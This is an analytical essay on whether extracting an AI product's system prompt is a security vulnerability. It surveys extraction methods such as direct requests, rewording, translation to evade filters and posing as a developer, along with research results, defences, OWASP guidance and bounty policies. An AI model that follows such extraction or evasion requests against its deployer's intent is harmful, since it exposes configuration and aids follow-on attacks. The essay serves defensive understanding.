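# Whether extracting a system prompt is a security finding

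## What a system prompt is and how it comes to be disclosed

A system prompt is the instructions that an AI product's developer places in the model's input ahead of the user's messages. Users normally do not see it. Most chatbots and assistants built on a large language model (a program trained to continue text) have one, because the developer usually starts with a general-purpose model and has to turn it into, for example, a coding assistant or a bank's help desk. Writing instructions in ordinary English is the cheapest way to do that.

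These instructions are often disclosed. System prompt extraction means getting a product to reveal its system prompt, word for word or in substance; guidance documents also call the result leakage. Security testers, whom companies hire to attack their products before criminals do, often extract the prompt and report this as a flaw. Whether they should report it is disputed. The software-security non-profit OWASP, in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, advises developers not to treat the prompt as a secret. According to SC Media's *Google Gemini bugs enable prompt leaks, injection via Workspace plugin*, the security firm HiddenLayer warned that an extracted prompt could help an attacker copy an application and learn how to manipulate it.

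### What the prompt contains

The following prompt is invented, for the chatbot of a bank that does not exist.

> You are the assistant of Larkfield Bank. Be friendly and brief, and avoid jargon.
>
> Customers may transfer up to $5,000 per day. Do not carry out a transfer that would take a customer over this limit.
>
> If a customer asks about another customer's account, reply: "I can't help with that."
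>
> Tool: send_transfer(from_account, to_account, amount). Moves money out of the customer's account.

The opening line sets the role and the tone. The transfer limit is a business rule. The line about other customers' accounts is a filtering rule, which tells the model which requests to refuse or which content to withhold. The last line is a tool definition, which describes a function the model may call and the inputs that function takes. The model only produces text. When that text is a call to send_transfer, the bank's ordinary software reads it and moves the money.

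Real prompts can be far longer. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, sort the contents of prompts into role, output format, tool use, reasoning steps and safety rules. In their test set, a prompt that only sets a persona is about 100 tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). The longest commercial prompts are about 4,000 tokens or more and tend to include all five kinds of content.

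### Why the model can repeat it

The model receives the bank's prompt and the customer's message as one sequence of tokens, even if the bank keeps the prompt in a file on its own servers and receives the message through a web page. Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, described how developers then built products by writing a fixed instruction, pasting the user's text after it and sending off the joined string. Chat systems today put markers between the developer's part and the user's part, and vendors train their models to give the developer's part more weight. But the markers are also tokens in the same sequence, and the model computes each token of its reply from everything that came before.

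Suppose a customer asks the bank's chatbot to send $6,000 to a landlord. The model can correctly decline only because the $5,000 limit in its system prompt is among the tokens from which it computes the reply, and for the same reason it can print the limit. The model can't use any part of the prompt without also being able to quote it. A developer can train or instruct the model to keep the prompt private, which makes quotation less likely but not impossible. Some disclosure is also good service, as when the chatbot tells the customer why the transfer failed and so reveals the substance of a line in its prompt.

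Conventional software separates commands from data more cleanly. A database, for example, can receive them through separate channels, so that it never runs a user's data as a command. Willison hoped for something similar in language models, with the instructions in one parameter and the user's text in another, but said in April 2023 that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the existing architecture. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or the user's. The security consultancy NCC Group, in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, traces it to this lack of separation between instructions and data. Training has since reduced the problem, but *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* (2026) still attributes successful injections to models that don't reliably rank the developer's instructions above the user's.

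A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce content its rules forbid. Extracting a system prompt can involve a prompt injection, or a jailbreak if the rules forbid disclosure, but it doesn't require either.

### Routes to disclosure

The simplest way to get a system prompt is to ask for it. In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) directly asked Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, and it printed 6,973 tokens of its own instructions. Its subagents, the helper models it delegates parts of a job to, refused at first but complied after the researchers told Claude Code to approach them more strategically.

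Rewording a request for the system prompt often works where a direct request fails. HiddenLayer's researchers built a test application on Google's Gemini Pro with a passphrase in the system prompt and an instruction never to reveal it. SC Media reported that when asked directly, the model replied that it had no system prompt. When the researchers reworded the request and asked for the answer in a different format, the model printed the passphrase along with the other hidden instructions.

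Zheng and colleagues automated this kind of persistence. Their program draws on 14 single-message techniques and 14 that unfold over several messages, and learns which work on a given model. They report success on all 41 commercial models they tried, with an average of 4.8 conversational turns for closed models and 1.3 for community-modified ones. However, they had no true prompts to compare against in this part of the work, so they counted an extraction as successful when repeated attempts and different techniques gave similar answers. A model can repeat the same wrong answer, and in 26.8% of cases the models misidentified their own developer, which suggests that at least some of the consistent text was inaccurate.

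The same researchers also tested defences on prompts they already knew, which gives firmer evidence of how well the defences work. A plain instruction not to disclose the prompt lowered the quality of what they extracted by 6.0%, and an instruction describing the known kinds of attack lowered it by 18.4%. Products that ordinary users configure seem to do no better. In a 2025 study cited by *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Ogundoyin and colleagues examined 14,904 custom GPTs (versions of ChatGPT to which users add their own instructions) and found that 92.2% were open to extraction.

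An outsider can also infer a prompt's content from the product's behaviour. Someone who asks the bank's chatbot for transfers of different sizes and notes where the refusals begin will soon learn the transfer limit. OWASP expects attackers to recover many of a product's restrictions this way. Researchers have also built tools that reconstruct a likely prompt from a product's replies to a fixed set of questions.

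Extracting a system prompt gets harder as products grow more complex. Li and colleagues tested an older extraction method on 150 prompts at five levels of complexity and found that it recovered less as the prompts became longer and more structured. It also recovered less when the user could see only the final answer, without the intermediate reasoning and tool calls. Their own method uses a template to rebuild the prompt section by section. On agents that operate phones, websites and PCs, it beat earlier methods by an average of 12.2% on similarity to the original text and 34.3% on similarity of behaviour.

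Word overlap can be a poor measure of whether an extracted prompt keeps the original's meaning. Li and colleagues give the example of a prompt that tells an agent to read a user's calendar and summarise upcoming events. A version that tells the agent to refuse these tasks scored 84 out of 100 on a common measure of word overlap, while a version that keeps the meaning but changes the wording and format scored 27. A claim that a tester "extracted the prompt" may therefore describe a near-verbatim copy with the opposite meaning or a loose paraphrase that is fully accurate.

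Some system prompts are disclosed through software rather than through the model's replies. A system prompt is text that a company stores and transmits, so ordinary software flaws can expose it, such as an error page that prints the whole request or a log file that anyone can open. Sometimes the company ships the prompt with its product. Anthropic distributes Claude Code as a package on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software, and outsiders have recovered prompts by decompiling that package. Zheng and colleagues compared one of these recovered texts with their own extraction of a subagent's prompt and measured a similarity in meaning of 0.94, where 1 is identical, which is decent support for their method in one case.

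### From a GPT-3 experiment to public collections

*Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022), a workshop paper from November 2022, is usually cited for the term "prompt leaking". It distinguishes two attacks on applications built on GPT-3, then OpenAI's leading model: goal hijacking, which makes the model print text the attacker chooses, and prompt leaking, which makes it print the application's prompt. Perez and Ribeiro tried both on 35 sample applications from OpenAI's website. The best hijacking attempt worked 58.6% of the time. The success of leaking depended heavily on phrasing. A bare request to print the prompt worked in 2.9% of trials, and disguising the request as a proofreading job raised the rate to 23.6%, the best leaking result.

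Willison had covered prompt leaking two months earlier, in a section of his September 2022 post. He included a working demonstration and a real case in which a Twitter bot that promoted remote work had revealed its initial instructions to a stranger. He also remarked that a carefully written prompt might become valuable intellectual property, an idea that has remained part of the debate.

Extraction became widely known through a case in February 2023. Microsoft announced a chat version of its Bing search engine on a Tuesday. The next day Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford, got it to print its instructions, as Ars Technica reported in *AI-powered Bing Chat spills its secrets via prompt injection attack* (2023). The instructions included the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. On Thursday another student, Marvin von Hagen, obtained the same list by posing as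 a developer at OpenAI. The match made it unlikely that the model had invented the text. By Friday Liu's original wording had stopped working, but he found another that worked. A Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the following week that the instructions were genuine.

Much of what Ars Technica printed was mundane, such as instructions to give informative answers and to avoid copyrighted song lyrics and jokes that could hurt a group of people. It included no passwords or customer data. But the prompt also contained a rule, which Willison reproduced at the time, that Sydney must decline requests for its rules because they were "confidential and permanent". Somebody at Microsoft or OpenAI evidently wanted to keep the rules from users. An AI-generated summary in the OECD's incident monitor, *Bing Chatbot Exposes Confidential Instructions After Prompt Injection Attack* (2023), treats the episode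 as a sign of security flaws.

GitHub users soon began collecting extracted prompts in public repositories. In May 2023, jujumilk3 opened *leaked-system-prompts*. In March 2025, elder-plinius started *CL4R1T4S*, with the declared aim of "system prompt transparency for all". A third collection, asgeirtj's *system_prompts_leaks*, covers products as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 and has about 70,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). Stars show interest but don't establish whether a given text is authentic. Researchers rely on these collections nonetheless. Li and colleagues drew on *leaked-system-prompts* and *system_prompts_leaks* for the commercial prompts in their tests.

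Some companies have stopped trying to keep their system prompts secret. After the prompt for v0, Vercel's tool for building web applications, appeared online, Vercel's chief technology officer, Malte Ubl, said the company had at first been "paranoid" about protecting it but had then dropped the effort. Willison's *Leaked system prompts from Vercel v0* quotes his reasoning that the prompt is of little use without the models, tests and user experience around it.

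### What testers call a finding, and the question in dispute

A finding is an item in a tester's assessment report, recorded with evidence, a severity grade and a recommended fix. Many testers derive the severity from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns judgements about a vulnerability into a score from 0 to 10. A tester who has shown no security harm can still report the observation as an informational finding, which carries no severity.

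A vulnerability is a narrower category, meaning a flaw that lets someone break a security property the system is meant to keep. The distinction affects payment. A bug bounty programme is a vendor's or platform's standing offer to pay outsiders for reports, and it pays only for vulnerabilities that qualify.

A disclosed prompt may also reveal an underlying flaw, meaning a design error such as a stored password or a missing permission check. If the bank's $5,000 limit exists only in the prompt, the bank's payment system lacks a check it should have, whether or not anyone reads the prompt.

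Security practice traditionally recognises three properties. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read a piece of information, integrity means that only authorised people can change data or how a system works, and availability means that the system is there when its users need it. Someone who has extracted the bank's prompt has not changed the bank's files or moved any money. Availability is unaffected because the chatbot still answers the next customer.

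Integrity is a little less clear. If the tester used prompt injection, the model followed the wrong person's instructions, and one could call that a failure of integrity. But that failure comes from the injection, which a tester can demonstrate and report separately, and it doesn't occur when the prompt is disclosed through a log file or in answer to a simple question. Published cases often combine disclosure with such a failure. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) cites CVE-2024-5184, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, as a sign of how serious leaking can be. In that case, crafted prompts made an email assistant expose its system prompt and bypass its execution controls, which led to unintended disclosure of data. The ability to bypass those controls would have been a vulnerability even if the prompt had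 been public.

The remaining property is confidentiality, which depends on what the product was supposed to protect. Sydney's instructions included a statement that they were confidential, while Vercel stopped claiming confidentiality for v0's. Larkfield Bank's prompt doesn't mention confidentiality, and even an instruction not to reveal the prompt might express a preference about how the product behaves more than a promise of security. The question is therefore whether disclosure alone, apart from the method used to obtain the prompt and any flaw the text reveals, breaks a security property the product was meant to keep.

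## The argument that a system prompt is not a secret

OWASP's advice not to treat the prompt as a secret implies that the answer is no, and Microsoft takes the same view in its rules on vulnerability reports. The reasoning behind this position has four steps:

1. A developer can't reliably keep text in the model's input from a determined user.
2. A protection that fails as soon as someone reads that text is a bad design.
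3. The developer of a sound product must therefore assume that users will read the prompt.
4. So disclosure alone breaks nothing that the developer had properly protected.

Researchers have tested whether developers can keep prompts from users. The idea that a system should stay secure even if its design is disclosed comes from cryptography and long predates language models. Most of the disagreement is about the conclusion, particularly the words "properly protected".

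### How reliably users can extract a prompt

In *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (2023), Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito made an early attempt to measure systematically how often prompts can be extracted. They gave prompts from three collections to 11 models from four families, then sent each model simple requests to repeat its instructions. They checked the results against the true prompts, counting exact and near-complete copies separately, and concluded that simple attacks reveal prompts with high probability.

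They also tried three real products: Google's Bard, Bing Chat and ChatGPT. In one request, they told Bard to print its "initialization" verbatim and translate it into German. Translated back into English, Bard's replies varied in wording but agreed in substance. They described Bard as a large language model from Google AI that could translate text, and most added that it could write creative content and answer questions. The text was uninteresting, but the agreement between replies is some evidence that it was genuine.

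Those models are now old, but Zheng and colleagues reported in 2026 that their program succeeded on all 41 commercial models they tried. That figure overstates what they obtained. Only one extraction (2%), from xAI's chatbot Grok, contained the actual prompt text. Another 29% included specific rules and priorities, and the remaining 68% contained little more than the model's identity and generic guidelines about being helpful, honest and harmless. The researchers also reached the models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. Customers who use a model that way normally write the system prompt themselves, so some of the 41 may have had no hidden prompt. A model without one could still describe its usual behaviour in consistent terms.

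Zheng and colleagues' tests on prompts they already knew are better evidence. In one test, they gave four models a prompt of 1,168 tokens, allowed each extraction method three attempts, and scored the results by how closely they matched the prompt in meaning. Raccoon, a fixed catalogue of requests published by other researchers in 2024, scored 0.950 on DeepSeek V3 but only 0.701 on GPT-4o. Zheng and colleagues' adaptive program scored 0.752 on DeepSeek V3 and 0.727 on GPT-4o. It beat Raccoon on GPT-4o, the hardest model, but tied with it on Claude Sonnet 4 and clearly lost to it on the other two.

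A plain request seems to achieve most of what a more elaborate attack can. In a separate test on Claude Sonnet 4, a request with no special technique scored about 0.80, and ten attempts with the full program raised this only to 0.889. The program was also tested on two real products, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, where it scored 0.872 and 0.671. Both are programming assistants with public source code, so anyone can look up their prompts. Evidence on the newest models is weaker, because asgeirtj's collection covers them but its texts may not be authentic.

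How much harm a paraphrase of the system prompt can do depends on what the developer wants to hide. An attacker can learn Larkfield Bank's transfer limit from a paraphrase, but not a usable password, because a password with one wrong character fails. The bank can't tell in advance whether the next attacker will get a paraphrase or an exact copy.

### What defences achieve

The simplest defence is to tell the model to keep its prompt private. The average effect, as noted, was small, but the results for individual models are instructive. Zheng and colleagues compared no defence, a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt, and a long instruction that described known attack techniques and how to respond to them. The scores again measure how close the extracted text is in meaning to the true prompt, so lower is better for the developer.

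| Model | No defence | Plain instruction | Description of attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.600 | 0.616 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.783 | 0.754 | 0.612 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.702 | 0.652 | 0.578 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.790 | 0.682 | 0.651 |
| Average | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |

Claude Opus 4.5 revealed slightly more with the plain instruction than without it, though the difference could be noise. The longer instruction helped on every model. Zheng and colleagues stress that no score fell below 0.5, and infer that attackers can still get substantial information. Their inference is probably right, but the scale is hard to interpret. A score of 0.587 doesn't mean the attacker recovered 58.7% of the text, and a generic guess at an assistant's instructions would also score well above zero.

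An output filter is software outside the model that reads each reply and blocks those that contain the prompt. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito considered a simple version that withholds any reply sharing five consecutive words with the prompt. An attacker can get around it by asking for the prompt in altered form, for example with a symbol between the words. A request in German, like the one made to Bard, is another way around a filter, because one that looks for English phrases has nothing to match in a German reply.

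A developer could instead use a second model to judge whether a reply reveals the prompt's content in any language or format. This should catch translations. But it might also block honest answers, such as the bank chatbot's explanation of why a transfer failed, and it wouldn't stop a customer from working out the limit by trial and error.

The most promising results come from replacing the prompt. In ProxyPrompt, a method Zhuang and colleagues published in 2025, the developer gives the model a substitute that produces the same behaviour but conceals the original wording. Zhuang and colleagues reported that this protected 94.7% of 264 combinations of model and prompt, against 42.8% for the next-best defence. These figures come from the method's inventors, and attackers who know about the method may find ways to adapt. Still, the figures are hard to reconcile with Zheng and colleagues' remark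 that prompt secrecy "is not achievable with current technology". Their controlled comparison tested only defences written into the prompt.

Encoding the system prompt, for example with a cipher, protects it less than it seems to. The model must be able to interpret the encoded text to follow it, and a user can ask the model to decode it. A substitute prompt avoids this weakness, but it must preserve the product's behaviour, and users can learn about the original prompt from that behaviour.

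The claim that developers can't keep prompts from users is therefore too strong. Developers can make extraction harder, perhaps much harder if the attacker needs the exact wording, but they can't hide a rule that the product visibly follows or guarantee that extraction will fail. This weaker claim is enough for the rest of the argument, because a defence that works 94.7% of the time is too unreliable to protect a bank password.

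### Kerckhoffs's principle

The idea that a protection should survive disclosure goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch-born linguist who wrote about military ciphers in 1883. An army can't keep a cipher system secret for long, because many people use it and the enemy will eventually capture some of them with their equipment. Kerckhoffs therefore required that the system cause no trouble if it fell into enemy hands. The only secret should be the key, a short piece of information that users can change whenever they suspect someone has learned it.

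Kerckhoffs wanted people to depend on a few secrets that they could protect and replace. A developer can rewrite a system prompt in minutes, so someone who wants to keep prompts private could argue that a prompt is more like a key than a cipher system. But changing a key works because the thief doesn't have the new one. A new prompt goes to the same model, so whoever extracted the old one can try again, as Kevin Liu did with Bing Chat.

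OWASP has long applied the principle to ordinary software. Its archived guide *Security by Design Principles* calls secrecy about how a system works a weak control that nearly always fails when it is the only one. The guide says an application's security should not depend on keeping its source code secret, and gives the example of Linux, which can be secure even though anyone can read its code. It says developers should rely instead on other measures, including limits on business transactions. Larkfield Bank has such a limit but wrote it into the prompt.

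Another reason to keep controls out of the prompt is that models don't always follow their instructions. A customer who has never seen the bank's limit might talk the chatbot into sending $6,000, or the chatbot might make a mistake. OWASP wants developers to enforce critical checks in software that is deterministic (it gives the same result for the same input) and that an auditor can inspect. This design would be worth using even if prompts could never be extracted, and it also lets the product tolerate disclosure.

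### The source-code comparison

People who think system prompts needn't be secret often compare them to source code, because the developer writes both, both determine how the product behaves, and users normally see neither. But the comparison can also support the opposite view. A tester who finds that a bank's web server exposes its own source code will report it, even if the code contains no passwords, because the bank had a dependable way to keep those files private and that protection failed.

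A website sends its JavaScript to every visitor's browser because the browser has to run it. Testers report a password or a missing check that they find in the code, but not the fact that they could read it.

Like the bank's code, the prompt sits on the company's servers, but the company passes it to a model that strangers can query and that can repeat whatever it receives. The JavaScript comparison is closer when the model reveals the prompt in a reply. If the prompt instead leaks through a log file that anyone can open, the case is closer to that of the bank's server, and the tester can report the open log file as an ordinary access-control flaw.

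Open WebUI, a program for running a private chat service, had a flaw of this kind. According to OSV's *Open WebUI Exposes System Prompt to Regular User* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws in open-source software, users without administrator rights could read system prompts set by an administrator. Each time a user logged in, the program requested a list of available models, and the response included their prompts. The entry carries a CVSS score of 6.5, with the impact on confidentiality rated high, and cites OWASP's entry on prompt leakage. The program did send users information meant for administrators, but the high confidentiality rating is harder to justify without knowing what the prompts contained, since the same users could probably have learned at least their substance by asking the models.

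### Secrecy as an extra layer

Secrecy can still be useful alongside other controls. An attacker who doesn't know the prompt has to send messages to find things out. Zheng and colleagues' program needed 11 turns to extract the instructions of GPT-5.2-Codex, a model for programming, and a company can log each of those turns and look for suspicious patterns. Meiri (2026), in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, recommends watching for this kind of probing. His employer, Akamai, is about to sell a detector for it, but the reasoning is sound, because an attacker has to do something noticeable to get a private prompt.

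The benefit is modest, though, because sending eleven messages takes only a few minutes. For a popular product, the delay also happens only once, because the first person to extract the prompt can post it in a public collection. An internal tool with 50 users probably gains more from secrecy than a chatbot with millions.

The main danger is that developers start to rely on the prompt's secrecy. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, OWASP currently advises that hidden text should not be the "sole" security control for authorisation or policy enforcement. That wording still allows secrecy as a supplement. Developers can check how much their product depends on it by asking what would happen if the prompt were published. Secrecy is a supplement if publication would only save attackers a few minutes, but it is the sole control if publication would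 let customers move money they shouldn't.

### What "properly protected" means

Suppose that Larkfield Bank's payment system rejects any transfer that would take a customer over $5,000 a day. A customer who reads this limit in the system prompt can't use it to get around the limit. If the limit exists only in the prompt, reading it may help a dishonest customer, who then knows which rule to argue against. Someone who holds that disclosure doesn't compromise anything that was properly protected will answer that a limit that exists only in the prompt was never properly protected.

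That answer is always available. If "properly protected" means "protected by something that survives disclosure", the conclusion is true by definition. A tester can't learn from this whether a particular product is sound, and still has to read the prompt and try the controls behind it. The argument does help the tester decide where to look. In the bank's case, the tester should use the extracted prompt as a clue and report the missing check in the payment system, which the bank can fix.

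The argument is less convincing where no better control exists. Some information is valuable only while competitors don't know it, and a check in another system can't restore that value once they do. Content rules raise a similar problem, because nobody can recognise every harmful request as dependably as a payment system can compare two numbers. If every available protection is imperfect, telling a developer to use one that survives disclosure doesn't help much, and disclosing the prompt might weaken an imperfect protection further.

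Meiri objects that disclosure helps attackers prepare other attacks. He describes attackers who first ask an assistant which tools it has, what permissions exist and which requests it refuses, and then use the answers to design an attack for that application. He says Akamai's research on more than 170 real assistants fits this pattern, and that some of the assistants resisted direct requests for sensitive data but revealed details of this sort. Zheng and colleagues also describe extraction as the reconnaissance stage of a larger attack.

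This is plausible, since attackers want to know how a system is laid out. But Meiri doesn't count the attacks that succeeded only because of what an assistant had disclosed, so his evidence shows that attackers can learn useful things from assistants but not how much that knowledge helps them. A defender of the argument can also accept all of Meiri's evidence and reply that the tools should withstand an attacker who knows their names.

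### OWASP's entry on prompt leakage

OWASP has not been entirely consistent about whether system prompt leakage is a risk. It added leakage at number seven in the 2025 edition of its list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models. It calls leakage a vulnerability there, but also writes that disclosure itself "does not present the real risk".

Most of the entry makes sense as a warning about what developers put in prompts. OWASP defines the risk as the possibility that a prompt contains sensitive information that outsiders were not meant to discover. It recommends storing such information elsewhere, not relying on the prompt for strict control of behaviour, putting guardrails outside the model and enforcing permissions in independent software. Only the advice on guardrails mentions keeping the prompt private, and there OWASP says that training a model not to reveal its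 prompt offers no guarantee. The entry is consistent if it is read as ranking a common design error, although its title names leakage, which is one way outsiders discover that error.

OWASP's examples are harder to defend. In one, a banking chatbot's prompt gives a transaction limit of $5,000 a day and a total loan limit of $10,000. OWASP classes these among internal matters "that should be kept confidential" and writes that the information allows attackers to bypass the bank's controls, for instance by exceeding the limit. But an attacker who knows the limit can exceed it only if the model alone enforces it, and then someone who had never seen the prompt might exceed it too. OWASP also calls the rule confidential in an entry that tells developers not to consider the prompt a secret, which is odd. It could have resolved this by saying that confidential rules don't belong in a prompt.

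One of OWASP's attack scenarios has a similar gap, because it doesn't explain what extracting the prompt contributed to the attack. An attacker extracts a prompt that forbids offensive content, external links and code execution, then uses a prompt injection to get past these rules and run code on the company's systems. The damage comes from the injection and from the product's ability to run code. Testers can therefore cite the entry for opposite conclusions, using its advice to argue for grading the underlying flaw or its examples to argue that the leak caused the harm.

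OWASP (2026) released a new edition of its LLM Top 10 in August 2026. According to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry is now LLM08:2026, Hidden Context Exposure, one place lower than before. It covers everything the developer's software puts in the model's input without showing it to the user, including tool definitions and retrieved policy documents. Invicti, which sells security scanners, quotes OWASP's advice to "design under the assumption that hidden context is discoverable". It reports that the entry describes exposure as amplifying other risks, with severity ranging from informational to critical.

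The ranking is weak evidence of how much harm disclosure does. OWASP gave three-quarters of the weight to a vote among practitioners and one-quarter to 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, of which 6,639 had enough detail to classify. An entry's position therefore mostly reflects how worried practitioners are about a whole category, and the category that covers system prompts now includes much more than them.

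The new edition also improves on the 2025 text by stating more clearly when exposure matters, judging by the security-training company SecureFlag's *Hidden Context Exposure Vulnerability in LLM*, which appears to follow OWASP's wording. Exposure becomes relevant to security when the hidden text contains or reveals secrets, policy logic, tool definitions or other details that "materially increase attacker capability". A tester can therefore record a harmless prompt as informational without contradicting OWASP.

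But the condition also gives some support to Meiri's objection. In one of SecureFlag's scenarios, an attacker extracts tool definitions that contain no password and bypasses no rule, but learns which functions to target and what inputs they take. Under the strict version of the argument, this is not a security failure, but under the new condition it might be, depending on how much help counts as "material". Products that can act on a user's behalf generally have tool definitions, so the meaning of "material" matters for most of them.

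SecureFlag also refers readers to CWE-200, a category in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses for exposing sensitive information to someone without authorisation. CWE-200 applies only if the information is sensitive, so it can't settle the matter either. The 2025 text has stayed in circulation. Ramdan, in *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), notes that OWASP's main web page for the list still showed the old entries after the new edition had come out.

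### Companies that publish their prompts

Some companies publish their system prompts themselves. Anthropic began doing this in August 2024 for the web and mobile versions of Claude. xAI put Grok's prompts on GitHub in 2025, after a public controversy over the chatbot's replies.

Zheng and colleagues used xAI's release to check their method, and their extraction from Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.89 against the official text. They also observe that Grok describes its instructions without resistance, which they call a deliberate choice "rather than a vulnerability". They counted it as a successful attack when GPT-5.2-Codex disclosed its instructions after 11 turns. In both cases a user obtained an account of the model's instructions, but the developers seemed to differ in whether they minded.

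Publication is decent evidence that a developer can design for disclosure in practice, because it shows that a product with a very large number of users can operate while anyone can read its main instructions. It is weaker evidence about the disputed cases, because the companies don't publish everything. Willison pointed out in May 2025 that Anthropic's published prompt for Claude 4 left out the tool definitions, including lengthy instructions for web search, which he read in a leaked copy. SecureFlag's scenario is about details of that kind. Anthropic's published prompts also don't cover products that other companies build on its models, since those companies write their own prompts.

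The fact that some companies publish their prompts also doesn't show that every prompt is harmless. Companies can remove anything they would regret disclosing before they publish a prompt, but they have less reason to check one they expect to stay hidden. Claude and Grok are also general-purpose assistants, so their prompts are unlikely to need a bank's loan rules, a customer's records or the login for a company's database.

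## What vendors and bug bounty programmes count as a vulnerability

Microsoft now rejects reports of extracted system prompts, whatever the prompt contains. Google has accepted them if the prompt held sensitive information, and 0DIN, a bounty programme run by Mozilla, lists a price of $100. Most AI vendors have no written rule for them.

### Rules that depend on what the prompt contains

Microsoft's rule also used to depend on the prompt's contents. Its 2023 announcement, *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, added AI-specific flaws to the scale it uses to grade vulnerability reports. One new category covered ways of learning hidden information by questioning a model, including extracting the system prompt or another user's messages. A report counted only if an attacker could be confident enough that the recovered information was accurate. Its severity depended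 on the classification of the affected data, and Microsoft named the system prompt as an example of such data.

Microsoft sorts data into four classes: public, general, confidential and highly confidential. If Larkfield Bank used the same scheme, a prompt containing only a transfer limit printed in the bank's brochures would be public, and extracting it would hardly matter. A prompt that described the bank's fraud checks might be confidential. This is a sensible way to grade disclosure because it starts from what the owner meant to protect. But an outside tester usually can't see how the owner has classified a prompt, and the owner may never have classified it.

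Microsoft has since dropped the rule. In a copy of the classification from June 2026, Microsoft writes that extracting a service's system prompt "is not considered to be a vulnerability". Extracting another user's input still counts as a vulnerability, rated Important if the input is confidential or highly confidential and Low otherwise. The severity table has a column headed "Data classification of system prompts/user input", which looks like a remnant of the older rule.

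The document gives no reason for treating the two kinds of text differently, but ownership is a likely one. Users own their messages and expect Microsoft to keep them private, whereas Microsoft writes its own system prompts and can decide that they don't need protection.

Microsoft's new rule applies to extraction "by interacting with the service or otherwise". Read literally, this includes finding a prompt in an exposed file. But Microsoft also says it assesses information obtained in other ways, such as through a misconfigured storage account, under its ordinary information disclosure rules. The two statements are compatible if the misconfigured storage account is the vulnerability and the prompt inside it adds nothing to the severity.

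Archived copies show only roughly when the change happened. Microsoft's bounty page, as revised in November 2024, excluded hallucinations (text the model makes up) in which the model "supposedly" leaked its prompt, which suggests that a genuine leak could still count. By May 2026 Microsoft had a broader exclusion, for "attacks that aim to leak (part of) the system/meta prompt". The classification probably changed in the same period, although Microsoft could have revised one document well before the other.

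Google also considered what the extracted prompt contained, but used this to decide whether to accept a report at all. Google's October 2023 criteria put prompt extraction in scope "only when sensitive information is present in the extracted preamble". A harmless prompt was out of scope, whereas Microsoft's scheme at the time might have given it a low severity. Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* still included the same test in March 2025. That programme paid between $100 and $13,337, depending on the probability and impact of an attack, and offered only public credit if both were low.

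Google didn't define "sensitive information" in those criteria. A working password would surely qualify, but a loan limit or a list of forbidden topics might not. The programme measured impact by privacy violations, financial loss and other harm to users, so a prompt that only embarrassed Google would probably have earned little.

It is less clear whether the test survived Google's reorganisation of its AI rewards in October 2025. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, the programme covers attacks that change a victim's account or data, leak sensitive information without the user's approval, or extract a model's parameters. It excludes prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues. The article doesn't mention prompt extraction. Extracting a prompt that contains a customer's records could presumably still qualify as a leak of sensitive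 data, for which Google pays up to $15,000 in its main products. The case is weaker for a prompt that contains only Google's own configuration, because the listed attacks mostly concern harm to a user.

The new programme was partly meant to clear up confusion. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* quotes Google's staff as admitting that "the scope of AI rewards wasn't always clear". TechRadar lists prompt injection among the vulnerabilities covered, but SecurityWeek reports that Google excludes it. Both could be partly right, since Google may reject a prompt injection that only changes what the model writes but accept one that an attacker uses to alter a victim's files.

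Google counts a flaw as an AI issue if interaction with the model is an integral part of it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A system prompt found in an open log file would not meet that definition, because finding it does not involve interacting with the model.

### The reasons for rejecting reports

OpenAI rejects reports about what its models write mainly because it can't fix the problems one at a time. In its security programme's rules as of November 2025, OpenAI says that model safety issues are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". It excludes reports about the content of prompts and responses unless they show an additional security impact on a covered service that OpenAI can verify directly. The rules don't mention system prompts, but this exclusion seems to cover a report that only reproduces the text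 of one. It wouldn't cover a report that used a password from the prompt to log in to an OpenAI server.

A company has good reason not to offer bounties for problems that are hard to fix, since it would keep paying for new versions of the same report, but that difficulty doesn't show that the behaviour is harmless. It also isn't always clear that a problem can't be fixed. TecnetOne's *Copilot and prompt injection security flaws or AI limitations* describes a dispute over reports about Microsoft's assistant, Copilot, which Microsoft judged against its public classification. A critic argued that Microsoft had failed to validate inputs properly and couldn't blame the limits of language models. TecnetOne similarly asks whether a behaviour can be a limitation of models if one company's product blocks it and another's doesn't. But even if Microsoft could make its prompts harder to extract, that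 wouldn't show that extraction does any harm.

Another reason for excluding a finding is that it affects only the attacker. In 2023 Microsoft excluded manipulated responses that appear only on the attacker's own screen. This makes sense for a jailbreak, since a user who gets a chatbot to insult them harms nobody else. It works less well for disclosure, where the harm comes from what the attacker reads. Copying a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) also affects nobody else's session, yet Microsoft rates the theft of a confidential model as Critical.

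Companies also worry that the model has invented what it reveals. OpenAI excludes getting a model "to pretend to give you answers to secrets", and Microsoft similarly excluded hallucinated leaks. This objection concerns the evidence in a particular report, so a tester can answer it by showing that the text is genuine.

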